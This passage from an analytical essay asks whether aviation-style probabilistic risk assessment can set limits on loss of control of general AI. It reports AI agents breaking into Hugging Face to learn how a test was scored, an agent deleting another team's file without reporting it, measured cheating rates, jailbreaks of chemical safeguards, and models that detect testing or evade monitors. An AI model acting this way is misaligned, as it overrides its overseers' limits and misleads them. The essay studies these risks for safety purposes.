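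*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI with prompts that help analysts find AI-related causes for each part of a control system. The paper demonstrates the adapted method on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

Carlucci and colleagues tried STPA on their generic AI company, using public documents from AI developers. They identified six losses and eight hazards. The control structure had three controllers: the safety team, the programmers and the coding agent itself. One line of their analysis runs as follows:

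| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control of the company's infrastructure or code |
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy |
| Safety constraint | If the company detects a mismatch, it must strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
| Unsafe command | The safety team shuts down an agent after it has already produced harmful output |
| Possible reasons | The company takes too long to decide, or the warning is delayed or lost |

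The line about late shutdown is useful because it applies whatever the agent is doing. Carlucci and colleagues also questioned whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough, given how fast agents act. An agent that takes one action every five seconds would take 360 actions in that time.

A related method, which looks for gaps in a plan before anyone builds the system, produced about 50 findings on AI companies' published safety rules. For example, the rules named someone with authority to expand a model's use but nobody with authority to reduce it. Companies may well have such a person without saying so publicly, but an outsider cannot check.

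These trials show that STPA can find specific weaknesses in the oversight of a general AI model, but not that it finds all of them. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they present the results as candidates, not a complete list.

Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple control system in normal operation. They did not fully address systems with several AI agents, and they consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI far more capable than today's. The gap on multi-agent systems became more important seven months later, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

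### Whether a short list of losses is enough

STPA supports an important reply to the argument about AI, which is that engineers can list the disasters they want to prevent even though they may not be able to list every cause. This is right, within limits, because people decide what belongs on a list of losses and can therefore make it complete. If a company, its regulator and the public agree that they want to prevent deaths, major financial losses and loss of control over AI, they don't need an accident to reveal a fourth item, though they may later add one.

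The list of losses depends on whose losses count. Carlucci and colleagues listed the losses of an AI developer, and treated deaths and the loss of control over critical infrastructure as losses to society, which would need a separate analysis. Barrett and colleagues report that writers on AI safety disagree about whether losing control is a harm in itself or a dangerous state that may lead to harm. People can agree on both points without predicting any failures.

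Severity is harder to settle because "loss of control over the company's code" could mean an afternoon spent undoing changes, or changes that nobody can ever undo. An analyst could split the loss by recovery time, much as engineers split brake failure by phase of flight. Splitting losses this way would make a short list somewhat longer, but it could remain manageable.

The reply fails because a target for "loss of control" is of little use unless someone can estimate the probability of losing control. The estimate could come from past events, the probabilities of the causes, or expert judgment.

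Past events provide very little evidence. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues put the number of catastrophic losses of control so far at zero. Suppose ten companies had each run advanced agents for three years without such a loss. By the 3 ÷ n rule, that would show only that the rate is probably below 10 percent per company per year. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million company-years without a loss, and the agents would have to stay much the same throughout.

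Even the count of zero depends on the definition. Barrett and colleagues quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The break-in at Hugging Face arguably meets that description. It does not meet the definition they quote from the *International AI Safety Report*, under which AI comes to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

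An estimate from causes still requires the analyst to list them, because a fault tree with "loss of control" at the top needs branches below it. Carlucci and colleagues contrast loss of control with cyberattacks, for which analysts can use a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data. Loss of control has no such catalogue, and they consider tests of how likely a model is to misbehave too immature to supply the numbers.

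That leaves expert judgment, such as the broad bands in Wisakanto and colleagues' method. Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank their hazards, because estimates from public information would give a "false impression of quantitative grounding". They leave the ranking to companies with their own incident records. Those records would help with common problems, such as delayed reviews, but much less with a disaster that no company has had.

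A short list of losses is useful even without probabilities, because engineers can turn each loss into testable requirements. For example, a company can require that it be able to stop an agent after an alarm in less time than the agent would need to cause serious damage. The company can measure its stopping time in a drill, but to estimate how long the agent would need, it has to know what the agent might be doing when the alarm goes off.

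## How AI developers and regulators use lists and numbers

By the end of 2026, several large AI developers had published short lists of the disasters they want to prevent and thresholds for when to act. Rules in Europe and California now call for both. Most of the thresholds describe in words what a model can do. The numbers that appear usually measure the size of a disaster or how often a model misbehaves in a fixed set of tests.

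### The European code and the California law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can meet them by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Companies that sign the code agree to assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They also agree to look for others by listing the risks a model could pose to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole and deciding which count as systemic. They then write scenarios for each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity, in numbers or in words.

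The code's four fixed entries and open search are the closest thing AI regulation has to a functional hazard assessment. The fixed entries keep developers from overlooking the best-known dangers, and the search might find a new one, but the code has no test of whether a developer has searched far enough. It also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what it should mean.

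Each developer sets its own acceptance criteria. For every systemic risk, it defines measurable tiers, based mainly on a model's capabilities, and leaves a safety margin. At least one of the tiers is one that the model has not reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it before going ahead. Aviation reverses this division of work, with the manufacturer listing the failure conditions and the regulator setting the limits.

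Under California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, a risk is catastrophic if an AI model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess such risks and what thresholds they use.

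In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, SB 53 specifies the damage x and a few broad scenarios s, but no probability p. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks, so it probably excludes failures that nobody could have foreseen. Its damage threshold is far higher than in aviation, where two deaths are enough to make a failure condition catastrophic. If an AI agent caused two deaths at each of 30 hospitals in separate incidents, none of the incidents would meet SB 53's threshold.

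### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with both sets of rules, uses the four European risks and figures for deaths and damage similar to California's. It sorts capabilities into three tiers for each risk except harmful manipulation. The tiers for two of the risks are roughly as follows.

| Tier | Cyber offence | Loss of control |
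|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model gives help that is already public, or useful technical help with known methods of attack | It completes complex tasks but falls short of experts, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | It lets small groups attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | It matches an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its reasoning |
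| 3 | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | It outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

None of these tiers contains a probability. OpenAI still describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Manipulation, one of the four named risks, has no threshold yet because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be a better way to deal with it than testing beforehand.

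OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by using test results, outside experts and what it calls "a holistic judgment". It treats the abilities it finds in one round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts might bring out more. In some cases it has counted a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about capability, but it does not help with a danger that has no tier.

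Thresholds written in words can still lead to action. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which roughly means that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This level comes from the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main set of safety rules. At the lower "High" level, OpenAI does not release a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it must also do this during development.

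OpenAI's leaders decide what counts as "sufficiently", with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

The break-in at Hugging Face also showed that the governance framework may not cover every model that could cause the dangers it lists. The framework listed both cyberattacks and loss of control before the break-in. But it applies to models that OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The agents in the break-in ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

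### Safety cases and a "low" risk

OpenAI tightened its rules after the break-in. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It expects that making them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This obstacle is slightly different from open-ended use, because even a model with one fixed job might acquire an ability that its developer had not planned for.

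OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

Before staff can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI runs two kinds of test. In the first, it looks for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction, so it needs a list of them. In the second, it replays records of past work by its coding assistant and observes how the new model behaves. This doesn't require a list and could reveal a failure nobody had listed, if whoever reviews the results recognizes it.

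Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had also used a word, "low", to rate the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Aviation uses words for probabilities too, but the FAA has given each one a numerical range. AI developers have no agreed range for "low", so two companies could use it for risks that differ by a factor of a thousand without readers being able to tell.

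### What a cheating rate covers

Precise figures exist for some kinds of misbehaviour. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates as high as 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

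Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, and Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting this.

The list behind this number is therefore clear and short. Each scenario makes up 4 percent of the score, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent. A model that cheated once in every 25 runs of each scenario would get the same score, although the first model has a specific fault that a developer might be able to fix. If Gray Swan added a 26th scenario in which GPT-6.2 Astra always cheated, the model's rate would rise from 0.8 to 4.6 percent.

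Small differences between models also mean little with so few scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to attribute to the small number of scenarios.

Rankings also change from one danger to another, so a buyer who knew only the models' cheating rates would not know how they ranked on other dangers. Google's newest models cheated more often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but they were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in web pages or documents.

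Gray Swan's figures for chemical weapons have a different limitation, which is the unit of exposure. An attempt to get round GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse succeeds 1.4 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Someone who gets an answer past the safeguards would also still have much more to do to build a working weapon, and Gray Swan does not claim to measure that further risk. Comparing agents on the same tasks is useful to a company choosing between them, even if it gives little information about the total chance of harm.

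### Building a number from scenarios

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want to connect test results like these to actual harm. They argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate, because harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well the target defends itself. They want developers to write out the steps from a danger to a harm and estimate the probability of each step.

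Touzet and colleagues also looked at five industries, including aviation, nuclear power and submarines. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks, much as the FAA bans designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe and sets probability targets. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI, but recommend research into AI that developers could prove safe, because firm guarantees are hard to give when developers train models on data instead of designing each part.

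In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a method for the probability estimates. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, analysts choose representative scenarios according to who attacks, what they attack and how. They break each scenario into steps and use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then judge how much a model with a given test score would change each estimate. A computer repeats the calculation many times with different values from the experts' ranges, which gives a range for the yearly damage.

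The basic calculation for a cyberattack looks like this:

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 groups each attempt an attack twice a year. An attack has four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and causes $2 million of damage if all four succeed. An attack's chance of success is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, so the expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each step's chance to 60 percent, the expected damage roughly doubles, to about $104 million.

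Steve Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI applied the method to several kinds of cyberattack, taking the steps of each attack from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They found that AI increased the risk across attack types, in some scenarios by making attacks more likely to succeed and in others by letting attackers work faster or bringing in people who could not have attacked before. A developer can use that information to choose safeguards even if the dollar figures are rough.

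Most current risk models treat the uncertain numbers as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. In the earlier example, suppose the experts think each step's chance of success with AI is equally likely to be 40 or 80 percent, which still averages 60. The expected damage is $104 million if the four chances vary independently, but about $174 million if they are all high or all low together. Modelling these connections takes more work because analysts must also estimate how the numbers vary together.

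The AI catastrophes that analysts most want to estimate have not happened, so risk estimates cannot be checked against past cases the way a flood model can be checked against a century of floods. Few experts understand both AI and the danger in question, so some researchers have tried asking language models for estimates instead. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is in question.

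The lower-bound problem also applies to these models, as the experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop stressed. The warning is more credible because Murray and others who build such models co-wrote the paper. Coverage is incomplete even for cyberattacks, the best-documented of these dangers, and nobody has an objective rule for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

A lower bound can still be enough to reject a model. If a regulator allowed $150 million of damage a year, the $174 million from this one kind of attack would exceed the limit, assuming the estimates were sound. If the regulator allowed $500 million, it couldn't tell from the same figure whether the model met the limit, because the other kinds of attack might add $10 million or $1 billion.

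The estimate of total damage matters less for ranking safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree widely on that total and still put safeguards in the same order. But the ranking can undervalue general safeguards. A filter that blocks one listed attack gets full credit, while a reliable way to shut down an agent gets none for the unlisted failures it might stop.

### Proposals for an overall limit

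Others have proposed starting from a limit on total risk, as British regulators did for Concorde. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants companies to show that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is no more than one in a hundred million. He compares this to what society demands of nuclear reactors. Losing control could lead to human extinction, so it is hard to argue that the limit is too strict.

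Applying the limit would raise the same problem that regulators had with Concorde. Dividing it equally among the European code's four risks would give each 2.5 in a billion, while dividing it among the 1,700 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository would give each about 6 in a trillion. Regulators would also have to decide whether the limit covered each company or all of them together, since ten companies that each just met it would have a combined risk of about one in 10 million.

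Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has asked AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a highly advanced AI. His own estimate is above 90 percent. The constant is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. Some of the project's scientists had worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton later said the test went ahead after they put the odds at slightly less than three in a million. Tegmark hopes that similar figures from several AI companies would create the political will for shared safety rules.

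To provide a basis for such calculations, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) measured how well weaker AI models could oversee stronger ones in four games. It estimated that, at the same gap in ability, oversight would succeed about 52 percent of the time in a debate game but only 9 percent in a war game. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which game best represents real oversight, and nobody knows whether any of them does. The bomb's physicists, by contrast, had one scenario and could work out from known physics whether the fire would spread.

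In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung favour explicit limits on risk in principle, because such limits refer directly to the harm people care about. But they consider current risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They propose instead that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on those thresholds.

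This could make the reasoning behind a threshold much clearer, but the numbers would still be hard to estimate. Suppose society accepted one AI-assisted biological attack in 10,000 years, and 1,000 people a year tried to carry one out with a model's help. Each person could have at most a one-in-10-million chance of success. A trial in which 100 volunteers all failed would show only that the chance is probably below 3 percent. Experts would have to judge whether it was low enough to meet the target, using scenarios that someone had thought of.

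In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety groups have promoted risk tolerances shaped by speculation about human extinction and a supposed arms race. They want society to choose these limits democratically, as they say it did for older dangerous technologies, and developers to use established safety methods. This is a good objection to Tegmark's figure of 90 percent, which has little evidence behind it. It is weaker against Russell's limit, because a society can decide how much risk it will accept before anyone can measure the risk.

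A company that releases a model after "sufficiently" reducing a risk still accepts some chance of disaster, even if it gives no figure, and outsiders cannot tell whether that chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, want more of these judgments made explicit. In *Declare and Justify*, they argue that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their safety tests, including the assumption that they have identified all the relevant threats. A developer that could not adequately justify such an assumption would have to stop development, so an incomplete list of threats would be a reason to halt.

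## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

Barnett and Thiergart's rule would be hard to apply to aviation, because aircraft manufacturers cannot prove that their lists of failures are complete either. Applying it only to AI makes sense if an AI developer's list is incomplete in some worse way.

The difference is one of degree if more of the same work would bring the risk from unlisted failures below the target. AI developers would then need longer lists, more tests and more experience, as aircraft engineers once did. It is one of kind if the work depends on a precondition that a general AI system does not meet, because then no amount of that work would be enough.

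Suppose a system has 100 unlisted failure conditions, and its engineers find half of the remaining ones each year. After ten years they will probably have found them all. Now suppose that 20 new conditions also appear each year because people keep finding new uses for the system. The number still missing then settles at

20 new conditions per year ÷ 0.5 (the share found each year) = 40

If the engineers work harder and find three-quarters each year, the number settles at about 27. It cannot settle below 20 unless somebody slows the arrival of new conditions, which is different work from finding them.

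Forty missing conditions may not matter if they are all mild or very unlikely, but the developer's safety case needs evidence that they are. Without that evidence, a system can miss its target in practice even if its omitted risk is low.

### Events that nobody can name

The strongest case for a difference in kind comes from *Dark Speculation*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors at Harvard (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that in most regulated fields, analysts already know what they are looking for. Doctors, for example, know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so the open question is how often a new drug causes it at a given dose. With the most advanced AI, many of the possible harms have never happened and nobody has seriously imagined them. Under those conditions, *Dark Speculation* argues, "probabilistic reasoning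 loses much of its meaning".

According to Carpenter and colleagues, people who assess advanced AI do not know all the ways it could fail. This goes further than the uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people know the possible events but not their odds. An insurer may know that a shop could flood without knowing how likely a flood is. Better flood records would solve that problem, but they would not help an insurer who does not know what else could happen to the shop.

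The argument rests on probability theory, which starts from a sample space, the set of all possible outcomes. For a die, these are the six faces. An event is a group of outcomes, such as "five or six". If two events cannot both happen, the chance that one or the other happens is the sum of their chances, so the chance of rolling a five or a six is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Mathematicians call this rule additivity, and countable additivity extends it to an infinite sequence of such events.

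Carpenter and colleagues argue that countable additivity requires events that people can describe and distinguish, so it fails if nobody can describe the possible outcomes precisely enough. The total risk of an aircraft was such a sum, p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N + O, where O stood for the combined risk of all failures missing from the list. If the argument is right, neither O nor the total has a meaningful value for a general AI system.

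The main issue is whether O describes a proper event, not whether the addition rule holds for infinitely many events. According to a footnote in the paper, some probability theorists, such as Bruno de Finetti, do without the infinite version of the rule, and a regulator with a hundred failure conditions needs only ordinary addition.

### "Anything else"

It does, because an analyst can complete any list by adding one more entry, "anything else". This entry cannot overlap with the others, and together they cover every possibility, so the probabilities add up as they should:

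P(anything else) = 1 − P(something on the list)

The event is also clear enough to check. After a crash, investigators can see whether the cause was on the manufacturer's list, even if they had not imagined that cause beforehand.

Philosophers of science call this device the catch-all hypothesis. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, which takes the idea from the philosopher Abner Shimony, defines it as the hypothesis that all the available theories are false. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its known rivals, and the catch-all covers rivals that nobody has thought of.

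Adding a catch-all makes the list of hypotheses complete, but it does not determine what probability the catch-all should have. Evidence can count for or against an ordinary theory because the theory predicts certain observations, whereas "something else" predicts nothing in particular. Shimony defended the "tempering condition", a principle of open-mindedness for setting the probabilities of hypotheses. Open-mindedness is a good reason not to give the catch-all a probability of zero, but it does not settle whether the probability should be one in ten or one in a billion.

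The statistician George Barnard accepted a "something else" entry on one condition. It works, according to Barnard (2015), in *The “catch-all” factor*, if people can tell themselves "in good faith" that something else is rather improbable. He gave the example of asking for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. The question amounts to a list of possible answers that only looks complete. (The metal might turn straight into vapour, for instance.)

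Barnard's condition is reasonable for choosing between scientific theories, where a leftover probability of 1 percent does little harm, but it is much too loose for a safety target. If the limit for all catastrophes is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a catch-all of 10⁻⁶ is ten times too high, even though one in a million would count as "rather improbable".

One way to avoid a false figure is to give the catch-all a range. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, describe it with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all. A range acknowledges ignorance, but a regulator needs to know its upper end. If the listed risks add up to 10⁻⁸ and the catch-all could be anywhere from zero to 10⁻³, the total might be a tenth of the 10⁻⁷ limit or about 10,000 times the limit.

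Philosophers disagree about whether the catch-all is sound. De Canson defends it in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* against the common view that it is defective. On her account, people who become aware of a new possibility are learning to make finer distinctions. This fits what engineers do when they discover a failure, which is to take one case out of "anything else" and give it its own row. Her account also implies that an unimagined AI disaster was always inside the sample space, contrary to the strongest reading of Carpenter and colleagues.

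### What a discovery leaves unchanged

Economists have studied how people should adjust their probabilities when they learn of a new possibility. The best-known proposal, from Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), is that the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities should stay the same.

Suppose a bank knows of two ways its payment agent can fail. It expects 75 percent of failures to be payments to the wrong account and 25 percent to be duplicate payments. Then a researcher shows that the agent sometimes obeys instructions hidden in an invoice. If the bank expects this to cause 20 percent of failures, the shares of the first two fall to 60 and 20 percent. If it expects 80 percent, they fall to 15 and 5 percent. The ratio between the first two stays at three to one in both cases, so the rule does not help the bank choose between 20 and 80 percent.

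Karni and Vierø (2016) later modelled people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine. In their model, a person's choices reveal how likely that person thinks such a discovery is. For example, a company that pays extra for insurance against "all other causes" seems to expect such discoveries. But the resulting number measures the company's belief, so a more optimistic company would reveal a lower figure without being any safer.

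The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson doubt that even the old ratios should always stay the same. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, they ask whether the usual rule of changing beliefs as little as possible applies to possibilities a person had never considered, and they are among the critics of Karni and Vierø's answer. The bank's ratios might change because hidden instructions are a good way to redirect a payment. Learning about them could make the bank more worried about wrong accounts but no more worried about paying twice.

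*Beyond Uncertainty* is more encouraging for risk analysts. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) observe that people seem to learn which situations are likely to produce surprises, even though they cannot choose what they are unaware of and each discovery surprises them. Aviation gives this some support, since the surprises with the 787's battery and MCAS both came from new features. An engineer can reasonably expect more surprises from a general AI agent than from a new set of brakes. This justifies more caution with the agent, but it does not show that the omitted risk is below one in a million.

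Evidence about the catch-all must come from outside the list. For airliners, much of it comes from service records, which are useful because the aircraft and its job change slowly and a crash is hard to miss. So the argument from sample spaces succeeds only in a weaker form. The probability of "anything else" has a meaning for a general AI system, but developers lack the evidence to show that it is low enough, so they still cannot meet a target. Whether they can ever get that evidence depends on how the system and its uses change.

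### Writing scenarios until they run out

Carpenter and colleagues propose that analysts use "dark speculation", in which one group writes a detailed story of a disaster that has not happened and a separate group estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost. The groups then repeat the process with a new story.

American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government programme asked them to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and a stated amount of radioactive caesium, and to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had happened, but the insurers could still estimate the cost because the scenario specified the place, the time and the wind direction.

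The paper divides harmful events into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Total risk is the sum of the three:

total risk = observed + imagined + unknown

Each new story moves something from the unknown group to the imagined one. The resulting estimate covers the first two groups only. Its advantage over a purely historical estimate is easy to calculate. If an imagined kind of disaster happens at a rate λ and costs ξ on average, and an analyst who writes no stories would notice only a share π of that risk, the analyst's estimate is too low by

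(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For a disaster that happens once a century, costs $10 billion and is 30 percent noticed, the shortfall is $70 million a year.

Having different people write the disaster stories and estimate their likelihood can also calm people. A vivid story about the end of the world might frighten readers into overestimating the danger, while experienced underwriters might judge it extremely unlikely. But nobody can check either group's work against a real loss until the disaster happens.

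This remedy seems to imply that the difference is one of degree. In the model nobody forgets a story, so if no new unknown events are added, every round leaves fewer of them. The paper notes that if each unknown event has some chance of happening, history would eventually reveal them all, though probably not in any finite time.

But the model does not guarantee that the unknown risk will fall below a chosen limit. Its stopping rule compares the cost of another round with the expected benefit, so a team might stop because the next story is not worth the money while the unknown risk is still a thousand times too high. The paper takes the remaining risk as given and does not estimate it.

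The outcome also depends on whether new dangers keep arriving. Carpenter and colleagues expect that analysts may learn about other car bombs from one car-bomb story, which would make later rounds less useful. They also expect that people and AI agents together might keep inventing new kinds of threat, and that the best policy could then be to continue forever. The earlier example of 20 new conditions a year is a case of this second kind. Their process would be worth running in either case, but it could complete the list to a given standard only if later rounds became less useful.

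The paper also mentions a difficulty that insurers of car parts don't face. A misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people who run it, might learn which harms people have imagined and are ready to detect, then choose others. The paper therefore suggests keeping some stories secret, although secrecy would make it harder for analysts to learn from one another.

### Dangers that respond to the analysis

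Aviation's probability targets, including the one-in-a-billion figure, do not cover deliberate attacks. When engineers define a failure condition, they account for external events such as gusts, lightning, icing and bird strikes, but the FAA circular's definition of an external event excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". The circular refers readers to separate industry documents on airworthiness security.

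There are good mathematical reasons to treat attackers separately. After the September 11 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a form of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism. Its defenders argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or a pump. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with several small counterexamples.

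In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker sees the ranking and avoids the top two, which are probably well defended, and the bottom two, which are probably too hard. He chooses the middle one. The attacks ranked highest now have no chance of happening, and any other ranking would have made itself wrong in the same way. A worn valve, by contrast, does not change how it fails in response to a fault tree.

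Secrecy does not remove the problem, because an attacker can do research of his own. Suppose plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B 60 percent, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. B looks like the obvious choice for the attacker, so a conventional analysis would put all the protection there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it will not. Then Brown and Cox calculate:

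| Defence | Lives saved if the attacker uses B (60%) | Lives saved if he switches to A (40%) and succeeds (30%) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect only against B | 900,000 | 0 | 540,000 |
| Protect partly against both | 800,000 | 800,000 | 576,000 |

The better defence does not depend on guessing the attacker's choice. Records of past attacks can mislead too. In another of their examples, one type of attack has succeeded 46 percent of the time and a second type only 11 percent. Yet among both skilled and unskilled attackers, the second is about twice as likely to succeed as the first. It looks less effective only because nearly all the skilled attackers chose the first. An AI safeguard could have a good record for the same reason, if the most capable models had seldom tried to get past it.

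*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a reply to a critic, connects this to the mathematics of sample spaces. If an attacker's decision depends on facts the defender does not have, its probability can be "mathematically unmeasurable" for the defender, because the events in the defender's model are too coarse to describe those facts. The defender could still add the missing facts to the model as unknowns. Brown and Cox recommend modelling what an attacker might learn, but they object to replacing that model with a single guessed probability.

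They also write that no such limitation applies to engineered systems. That was a safe claim about the engineered systems of 2011. But an AI agent, though engineered, can resemble an attacker if it can learn about a safeguard and change its actions in response. This can happen without malice when the safeguard prevents the agent from finishing a task, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how a test was scored.

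Wisakanto and colleagues describe the same difference as one of "strategic depth". Traditional engineered systems follow physics and fixed rules, so analysts can multiply the known failure rates of their parts. Analysts cannot easily split a modern AI model into parts with their own failure rates, and the ways it fails can change over time. Wisakanto and colleagues call this a "fundamentally different class of hazard".

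Developers have advantages over people who defend against terrorists. They own the agent, can run it thousands of times in the same situation, and can often read its reasoning. Each of these reduces the amount of information the agent has that developers lack. These advantages shrink if the agent detects tests and behaves differently in them. An agent is most like a terrorist, and least like a valve, when it can both look for ways around safeguards and detect when someone is watching.

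### The case for degree

The best argument for a difference of degree is that aviation never had the complete list of failures that AI supposedly lacks. Boeing missed a way for a battery to catch fire, and in nuclear power, reactor analysts generally discounted floods. The FAA's principles of fail-safe design allow for such gaps by including safety margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions".

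This refutes any argument that treats a complete list as the precondition. The two cases may still differ in kind, because surprises become rarer as a type of aircraft accumulates flight hours, and the industry can check that they do.

Carpenter and colleagues weaken their contrast between AI and older fields when they say that the possible failures in older fields are infinite in theory but "usually quite manageable" in practice. If an infinite set can be manageable, the inability to list every AI failure does not show that AI differs in kind. They also point out that medicine needed more than a century to develop the standard terms, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that let people count the harms of drugs. Before then, giving a drug to more patients would not have produced a reliable rate of liver damage, because doctors could not consistently identify it. By the criterion used here,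 that was a difference in kind, but medicine overcame it by developing those tools, and AI developers might do the same.

Another reply is that people care about only a few losses, but a short list of losses doesn't give their probabilities. A further reply is that developers can restrict how a system is used. This can restore several preconditions at once, but only by making the system less general.

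Most writers on this question don't divide into two camps as neatly as their language suggests. Carpenter et al. and Wisakanto et al. both describe a difference in kind, but then recommend more systematic work, which would suit a difference of degree. Jackson et al. draw a sharp contrast between AI and older industries but also build better risk models. Brown and Cox argue for a difference in kind, but only where an intelligent opponent is involved. Khlaaf, like Bloomfield and Rushby, thinks engineers can assess AI for a particular use but have difficulty when they try to assess every use together.

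Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, come closest to identifying which AI systems have risks that analysts can estimate. They divide risk into the hazard, the people and property exposed to it, and how vulnerable those are. In an earthquake, these are the shaking, the town and the quality of its buildings. Analysts might be able to estimate all three for an AI system that follows explicit symbolic rules in a controlled setting. They struggle to estimate any of them for a general-purpose system, because they do not know what people will use it for or who will be affected.

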